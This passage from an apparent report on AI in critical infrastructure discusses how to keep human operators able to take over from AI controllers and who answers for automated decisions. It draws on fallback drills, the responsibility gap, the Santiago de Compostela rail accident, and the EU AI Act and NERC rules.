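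The form of the advice affects how much practice operators get. In the simulated formaldehyde plant of *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the software names the cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounds and gives a short procedure to follow. This saves time, but the software does the diagnosis instead of the operator. Bainbridge warned that operators who follow advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. GridOptions, one of the first AI advice tools in a grid control room, leaves operators more to do. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), it offers several plans for relieving grid congestion, and operators keep full control.

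When there is time, a simple remedy is to have the operator record his own judgement before he sees the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that this helped trainee teachers in a randomised experiment. An operator facing the hot-exhaust alarm could first press a button for "hot turbine" or "broken sensor". This would take a few seconds of his six minutes, and every alarm would give him practice at diagnosis, provided somebody later told him the correct answer.

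The button would also produce useful data. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a doctor's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. If such records for 200 alarms showed that operators had changed a wrong answer to a right one 24 times and a right answer to a wrong one 6 times, the advice would be helping overall. The six cases would still be worth checking closely, since they might all involve the same sensor.

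### How to keep the skill

Bainbridge's most direct suggestion is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. This can take little extra steam. If the AI maker's figure is right, the distillation column at Yokkaichi uses 40 percent less steam under AI control than under manual control, so an hour by hand uses about two-thirds more steam than an hour with the AI. If five crews each ran the column by hand for an hour a month, the extra steam would be less than half a percent of the month's total. Crews should do this while the process is steady and someone is ready to switch the AI back on.

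Operators can't practise serious faults on a running plant, so they need a simulator. A crude one is enough to teach the basic behaviour of the process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a faithful copy of the plant. A crew that practised four simulated takeovers a year would complete 40 in ten years, in addition to the one real case. The instructor should choose faults the crew isn't expecting. Grid operators also need to practise restoring supply after a collapse, as ENTSO-E's panel recommended after the Spanish blackout.

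No simulator can contain a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wants training to include general strategies and problem-solving as well as fixed responses. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. A crew might practise steadying the plant, finding a second source for a suspicious reading and listing what has changed in the past hour.

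Operators also need instruments that keep working when the AI fails. Bainbridge reports a suggestion to wire the main readings directly to their displays and to use software displays for the detail. Training does not help people whose only screen has frozen, as on the Cambrian line. Having the AI display what it is doing is a weaker safeguard. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that such displays helped when the automation controlled single components. An experiment with automation that carried out whole procedures did not reproduce the benefit.

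Running a system by hand may take more people than running it with automation. In the signalling trial by Balfe and colleagues, signallers spent more than three times as long using the trackerball when they set routes by hand as when they worked with Automatic Route Setting. If a railway gave one signaller two such workstations because the automation left him time to spare, a failure would raise the share of his time spent on the trackerball from 24 to 86 percent, and he would still have phone calls to answer. The railway would have to keep a colleague on call or run fewer trains. If the colleague needs an hour to arrive, the railway's plan for failures should list the trains to cancel in that hour.

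Somebody must also have the authority to start the fallback. A 2026 proposal for petrochemical plants would let the console operator do so without waiting for AI specialists. The operator could act when the AI loses its data or behaves erratically, when the plant nears a safety limit, or when the AI's advice conflicts with what the operator sees. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stays off.

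### What to measure in a drill

The same proposal would make fallback a requirement that an owner can test, such as running the plant for 72 hours without AI within agreed limits. The Mail & Guardian article makes a related proposal for electricity networks. Each organisation would work out its minimum decision capability, meaning the smallest set of people, information, communications and procedures with which it can still make essential decisions safely. Control rooms would then occasionally run with part of their AI unavailable.

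A drill should give results that the owner can compare from year to year. The failures in this table are invented.

| What to measure | How to record it | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to regain control | Minutes from losing the AI until the plant stays within its limits | 50 minutes against a target of 30 |
| Errors | Wrong actions, missed alarms and needless shutdowns, compared with normal running | The crew overcorrects a level and misses a leak |
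| Operations that must stop | Everything the crew postpones, slows down or needs extra approval for | Nobody can start a second unit by hand |
| Endurance | Hours of safe running, including a change of shift | The night shift has no one who knows the manual method |
| Coverage | Share of operators who have done the drill in the past year | 12 out of 20 |

The 30-minute target is an example from the petrochemical proposal, and neither it nor the 72 hours is based on data. An owner should set both according to how fast the plant drifts out of its limits and how long a replacement for the AI would take to arrive. A few successful drills don't rule out a high failure rate. If five crews each pass four drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because at that rate all 20 drills would succeed about one time in twenty.

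Some drills should leave the AI running but make it untrustworthy. The Mail & Guardian article describes an exercise in which a data source becomes unreliable, sensors conflict and a cyber incident cuts off part of the network. Operators then learn that the AI still works but they can no longer rely on its recommendations. The exercise tests how soon they reduce the AI's authority and who can do so, a harder task than reacting to a blank screen.

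People may even repeat an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample, and then continued without it. Earlier work had found that people kept making the same error, and warnings reduced this. A drill should therefore include some cases the AI is known to get wrong.

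The drill should also cover the return to normal. Under both proposals, the AI should not get its full authority back as soon as the immediate fault is repaired. In the petrochemical version, engineers first find the cause. For a while after that, the AI only gives advice, and operators run the plant and compare its advice with their own decisions. This also gives them practice on the real plant.

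### Putting the experts' skill into software

A company could try to record what experienced operators know before they retire and build it into the AI, so that the skill remains after they leave. This can work, as it did with the formulas fitted to clinicians' decisions, and software doesn't lose a skill between emergencies. In Gibson's article, a sales executive at Schneider Electric describes operators checking the AI's predictions against real conditions in the plant, and says their feedback improves later models.

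That feedback becomes hard to get when the last veterans leave. A plant changes as parts wear and suppliers are replaced, so someone must be able to tell when the model's prediction about a heat exchanger is wrong. New operators can do this only if they have learned to judge the heat exchanger themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a trainee who always gets step-by-step prompts may complete an operation without a lasting understanding of it. Its test of that understanding is whether the trainee still performs well without the prompts.

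Skill stored in the AI is also unavailable whenever the AI is off, which is when the fallback depends on it. The company could avoid this by storing the skill in a separate, simpler system. The turbine's standard schedule already works this way. Operators don't need to match the AI's skill where a simple program can keep the plant safe.

### When a fallback is not worth its cost

Drills and spare staff cost money every year, and an owner may never need them. Their value depends on how often operators have to take over and how much a failed takeover costs. Suppose drills and spare staff cost €200,000 a year and reduce the chance that a takeover fails from 30 to 10 percent, and a failure costs €3 million. With one takeover every two years, they prevent an average of €300,000 in losses a year. With one every 20 years, they prevent only €30,000 a year, and a failure would have to cost more than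 €20 million to justify them.

A national blackout costs far more than that, and the grid can't simply shut down safely, so grid companies should pay for a fallback even if they rarely use it. The owner of a single chemical unit might do better to let it shut down automatically, which Bainbridge herself recommends where a shutdown is simple and cheap. In the case of the hot-exhaust alarm, the trip protects the turbine if both the software and the operator fail, so operators can manage with modest practice at reducing the load. The owner should still make sure that someone can diagnose a broken sensor and restart the turbine.

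Owners who count only the AI's own failures can easily underestimate how often operators will have to take over. They may also have to switch the AI off because of a cyberattack, a lost data link or a fault the supplier has found at another customer's plant. A bad software update could put every plant with the same AI on manual control on the same day, and none could borrow experienced operators from the others.

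## Deciding who answers for the outcome

An owner who lets software reduce a gas turbine's load by itself must also decide who will answer for what it does. Suppose the software cuts the load unnecessarily on a freezing evening, when the grid has no reserve power, and a district loses electricity. The residents can't question the software, sue it or dismiss it. Many people conclude that a person should make every decision that could kill someone or black out a city, even when a machine would decide more accurately.

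### The case for a person who can answer

Answering for a decision means explaining it to the people it harmed, taking the blame if it was a bad one, and making up for the damage where possible. A machine's log of its readings and commands may be more accurate than anyone's memory, but a bereaved family is unlikely to accept it as an explanation. The machine also loses nothing if an inquiry finds it at fault.

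The prospect of an inquiry may also make people careful. A signaller who knows he will have to justify sending a train past a signal has a reason to make one more phone call. Some decisions are also not purely technical, such as choosing which districts to disconnect when a grid is short of power. Residents of those districts have a fair claim to hear the reasons from someone they can challenge and, through their elected representatives, replace.

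These are good reasons for having someone answer for the outcome, but they don't show that this person must make each decision as it arises. When a bridge collapses, investigators turn to the engineers who calculated its strength, the company that built it, the owner who should have inspected it and the authority that approved it. They can do the same for a machine, as EPRI did after the turbine accident at the Salem nuclear station.

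People can also settle questions of value in advance. A grid company can publish the order in which it will disconnect districts, a regulator can approve the list, and relays can carry it out in a fraction of a second. Residents then know whom to challenge and can do so before an outage.

### The responsibility gap

The comparison with a bridge assumes that engineers can know how their product will behave. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this assumption fails for machines that learn. Nobody writes the rules that a learned controller follows, and if it keeps learning in service, its behaviour can change. Its makers can't fully predict it and its operators can't fully control it, so it seems unfair to blame either for what it does. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

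*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung et al., 2025) describes the responsibility gap as a mismatch between who is responsible on paper and who is in control. We normally hold people responsible if they knew enough, had control and helped to cause the outcome. With a learned system, there may be nobody who meets all three conditions. The paper lists four forms of the gap from earlier research. The table applies them to an invented case in which a learned controller disconnects a town.

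| Gap | What is missing | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Designer, owner and operator all followed accepted practice |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to those it harmed | The engineers can't reconstruct why the controller chose that town |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain it to the public | The regulator approved the controller without being able to examine it |
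| Active responsibility | Anyone who saw it as his job to prevent the harm | Each company assumed that another had tested for this |

An owner can narrow the gap by limiting what the controller may do. In the earlier example, engineers let a turbine's learned controller send between 8 and 12 percent of the gas to the pilot flame. They can't predict which value it will choose at a given moment, but they can test the flame over the whole range and answer for all of it. They couldn't do this for an AI agent with permission to send any command to any equipment, because nobody can test every combination. But whoever gave it that permission had plenty of time to consider the risk and can answer for taking it, much as the owner of a dangerous animal answers for what it does.

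The law can also separate compensation from blame. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products that reach the market from December 2026, people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. A successful claim compensates the victim, but it doesn't establish who should have acted differently.

Mao and colleagues want at least one person to keep both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. They propose a method for finding gaps while a company is still specifying its software. Experts rated the resulting documents higher on average than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. But most participants were students, and the researchers have not validated it in a real industrial project.

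### When a person takes the blame for a machine

The easiest way to close the gap on paper is to require a person's signature. That person can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, the person takes the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. The Straits Times quotes her description of a human who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". She added that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

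A supplier can easily shift blame to the person using its system by adding an "approve" button. If the system's advice is wrong, the supplier can point out that a person approved it. If the inquiry stops there, the railway or power company dismisses or retrains that person and puts someone else in front of the same screen. After the Bad Aibling train collision, a court convicted a dispatcher who had made grave errors, but his sentence did nothing to improve the control desk.

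The Straits Times column argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. On the Cambrian line, for example, the designers would have had to build something better if they had known the signallers' check would be worthless.

### Time, information and authority

An owner can check in advance whether the person who signs off on a decision can fairly answer for it. That person needs time to reach his own view, information that could show him the machine is wrong, and the authority to decide otherwise, in practice as well as on paper. If any of these will be missing, the owner should instead name whoever set up the arrangement as the person responsible.

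Researchers on human oversight use similar conditions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt an account in which overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, know enough, are in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and want to do the job properly. The list does not include time, but the other conditions are of little use to overseers who have no time to act.

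Suppose a railway installs software that proposes routes, and a signaller has to approve 200 proposals an hour. If 190 of them take ten seconds each to check, and the other ten take four minutes each because he has to compare plans or phone another control room, checking an hour's proposals will take him nearly 72 minutes. He will have to approve some without checking them, and afterwards nobody will be able to tell which.

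Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is about the same pace, at just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. The four small workshops studied how people experience such work, so they can't show how many errors a signaller would miss, but a signaller would have to keep up this pace for a whole shift rather than 20 minutes.

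The signaller may also lack information and authority. If his screen shows only the proposal and the software's reasons for it, he has nothing to compare it with. Even if the rules let him reject any proposal, he will soon learn to approve them if a rejection needs a written explanation and counts against him when trains run late, while an approval takes one click.

The interlocking would still keep trains apart, so a bad proposal would usually cause delays rather than deaths. Even so, at eight hours a shift and 200 shifts a year, he would decide on 320,000 proposals a year. If one in a thousand is bad and he catches half of those, he approves 160 bad proposals a year in his own name.

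The railway could instead ask the signaller to approve only the ten difficult cases, which would take 40 minutes of each hour and leave him time for the phone. The software would carry out the other 190 proposals without his approval, and the manager who authorised this after trials would answer for them. The signaller would have real control over the cases he still approved, though they would be only 5 percent of the total. Somebody also has to answer for the sorting rule, which becomes the weak point because the signaller never sees a difficult case that the software has classed as simple.

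The railway can also test whether the person approving the machine's proposals is checking them. It can compare the time he spends on each one with the time a proper check needs. It can also use a simulator to mix 50 bad proposals in with good ones. If he stops 45 of the bad ones, he is making decisions, but if he stops only five, he is approving most proposals without a proper check.

Anybody could use these questions as an excuse by claiming afterwards that he was too busy, so it matters why he lacked time or information. A signaller whose employer gave him too much to do is in a different position from one who wasn't paying attention. After the derailment at Santiago de Compostela, Spanish judges had to weigh a driver's inattention against the way other people had set up his work.

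### Santiago de Compostela, 24 July 2013

At 8:41 that evening, a passenger train from Madrid to Ferrol derailed on the Angrois curve, near Santiago de Compostela station in north-west Spain, according to the official report, CIAF's *Informe final sobre el accidente grave ferroviario nº 0054/2013* (2014). Eighty people died and more than 140 were injured. The speed limit on the curve was 80 kilometres an hour. The train had approached at about 200 and was travelling at 179 when it derailed, a figure that Spain in English's *Spanish train driver and safety director convicted over deadly 2013 crash* (2024) attributes to investigators. The sideways force on a train in a curve grows with the square of its speed, so at 179 it was five times as great as at the limit.

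The driver, Francisco Garzón, had been on the phone with the conductor, who had called about passengers getting off at Pontedeume, further along the route. According to Crónica Económica, the trial judge found that the call was not urgent and that Garzón lost track of where he was and missed signals that would have warned him of the curve.

Automatic equipment could have braked the train. ERTMS, the European system that includes ETCS, supervises a train's speed continuously and brakes it if it goes too fast. This train was running under ASFA, an older Spanish system. In 2018 a witness told an inquiry by the lower house of Spain's parliament that ASFA warns the driver where to brake but supervises the train's speed only near certain signals. He considered this the main cause of the accident.

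The train did have ERTMS on board, but it had been off since June 2012. According to Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, the system had memory overload and failed to read the first track beacons between Ourense and Santiago, which caused unwanted stops and delays. Renfe, the train company, wanted to run on ASFA instead, and ADIF, which manages the track, agreed for a month. Thirteen months later ERTMS was still off. The ERTMS equipment on the track also ended a few kilometres before the curve where the train derailed, at kilometre 84.4, so switching the train's own equipment back on might not have been enough. One court expert said the accident would never have happened if ERTMS had been live as far as kilometre 88.

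In July 2024 a judge in Santiago convicted both Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, ADIF's former safety director, of causing the deaths and injuries by gross negligence. She sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. La Voz de Galicia's *La sentencia del accidente de Angrois* (2024) reports that she questioned the prosecutor's argument that the driver had made the curve dangerous. In her view the curve was dangerous in itself, and ADIF had not even considered the many technical ways to reduce the danger.

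On 23 January 2026 the provincial court of A Coruña upheld Garzón's sentence and acquitted Cortabitarte. *Caso Alvia* (López Carbia, 2026) summarises the court's reasons. Garzón had repeatedly ignored visible and audible signals during an unnecessary call. Cortabitarte had followed the standards of the time for opening new lines, and the court found no specific required action that he had failed to take. It also found no near certainty that a different risk assessment would have prevented the derailment, and that he had no power to decide where to install ERTMS or how to configure ASFA.

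One of the three judges dissented. She thought there had been a duty to assess the risk at the curve properly, and that the driver had instead been left to carry all of it. Nobody can appeal the ruling to Spain's Supreme Court. Renfe's insurer has to pay more than €22 million in compensation.

A train braking at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 42 seconds and 1,600 metres to slow from 200 to 80 kilometres an hour. Judged by the three questions, Garzón can fairly be held responsible for his part. He knew the line, he could have ended the call, and nobody else controlled the brake. He lacked information only because he had stopped attending to it.

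Cortabitarte's case is harder. He had more than a year and the authority to refuse the switch to ASFA. The judges disagreed about whether he should have ordered a risk assessment to get the missing information, and the majority found that the more important decisions were not his. If the majority is right, no court has convicted whoever made those decisions.

A criminal court has to decide whether one person's failure caused one accident, but a railway also has to consider how often such failures will happen. Suppose drivers forget to brake for a curve once in 100,000 passes. With 20 trains a day, one will derail about every 14 years, whoever is driving. Automatic braking that fails one time in 1,000 would lengthen the interval to about 14,000 years. The people who leave the curve without automatic braking are therefore responsible for accepting a derailment every 14 years, even though each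 driver is still responsible for his own lapse.

The case was still unsettled in late 2026. Europa Press' *Trece años de Angrois* (2026) reported a request to pardon the driver and appeals to the Constitutional Court. A judge then supported a partial pardon, according to RTVE's *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia* (2026). In October a judge suspended the driver's entry into prison while the government considers the pardon request, according to elDiario.es' *La jueza suspende la entrada a prisión del maquinista del Alvia* (2026). In *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada*, Pérez Vilar (2026) reports the victims' association's regret that after 13 years "nobody is responsible" (in translation).

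In November the association asked the transport minister to review the official investigation, arguing that it was not independent and put all the responsibility on the driver. La Voz de Galicia's *La reunión de las víctimas de Angrois con el ministro Carlos Cuerpo* (2026) reports that the association received no firm commitment. Under Spanish law, such investigations look for causes and never determine guilt, but a report that focuses on one person can easily affect whom the public blames.

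On the day of that meeting, the Spanish government approved a decree that strengthens the authority of railway staff. Another accident, at Urda, had killed 69 people. According to Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba un decreto que faculta a maquinistas a parar* (2026), staff may stop a train or refuse to start it if they see a grave and imminent danger, and must report this without delay. They may also report risks confidentially. The right to stop would help a driver who sees damaged track ahead. A driver who objected to running without ERTMS for a year would probably have had to report the risk instead, because that danger was grave but hard to call imminent.

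### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight apply only to AI it defines as high-risk. The Annex III entry on infrastructure covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the AI, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a grid company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

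These articles require that a person can intervene, but they don't require a person to make the decision. Sharma and Pursiainen also read the Act as permitting fully automated operation. Legislators required more for remote biometric identification systems. Under Article 14, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Article has no similar requirement for electricity or water.

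The two articles also cover information and authority better than they cover time. A company could give a well-trained operator full authority to reject any proposal, send that operator 200 proposals an hour, and claim to comply. A regulator could reasonably reply that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the EU's definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. On this reading, Siemens Energy's flame tuner probably has no safety function.

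The software for the hot-exhaust alarm is a borderline case, because it looks like a safety component if its supplier sells it as protection against damage, but like optimisation if the supplier sells it as a way to avoid expensive trips. The original definition also covered components whose failure would endanger people or property, and recitals are not binding by themselves. An owner should therefore read the amended Article 3 before relying on the exclusion. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text.

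These articles largely do not cover railways. The infrastructure entry in Annex III includes road traffic but not rail. Railway products come under Annex I, Section B, a list of existing product laws that includes the directive on rail interoperability. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to AI in those products, but the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it writes new rules under the railway directive. The AI Act might therefore impose no direct duty of human oversight for the signaller's 200 proposals an hour, though railway safety law would still apply.

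The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* (2026) puts these delays at 16 and 12 months. According to the amending law's recitals, the causes were late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. In general, the Act does not cover high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. An owner who installs software in 2026 may therefore be free of these duties for years.

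### Who may cut off customers in the United States

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires transmission companies to act to keep their area stable, staff their control desks with certified operators, and plan for cutting off customers manually in an emergency. The operator on shift normally has the authority to black out part of a city to save the rest without first asking a manager.

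NERC's standards make sure that a qualified person can decide to cut load. They also provide for automatic load shedding, so they don't reserve that decision for people.

Authority alone did not stop the blackout of 14 August 2003, which began in Ohio and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Official investigators found that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented it from spreading. The local operators had the authority to do this, and they had about an hour to act after the first important line failed. But their alarm software had stopped working without their noticing, so they did not know how serious the problem was.

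The investigators also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut load under approved guidelines. Fear of blame can make an operator hesitate when a small blackout would prevent a large one, which weakens the argument that personal accountability always makes people decide better.

### Naming people before anything goes wrong

For the hot-exhaust alarm, the owner can write down beforehand who answers for each decision.

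| Decision | Time available | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature at which the turbine trips | Months | The engineer who sets and reviews it |
| How the software tells a hot turbine from a broken sensor | Months | The supplier, within the conditions it has specified |
| Letting the software act if the operator has done nothing after three minutes | Weeks, with simulator tests | The plant manager who authorises it |
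| How many alarms one operator has to handle | Months | The owner |
| Cancelling a load reduction | A few minutes | The operator, if he has a separate temperature reading |

The list is useful only if the people on it have agreed to it and could have refused. The owner should also compare it with the contracts. If the supplier has excluded liability for faulty sensor readings, for example, the owner will bear their cost and may want to buy another sensor.
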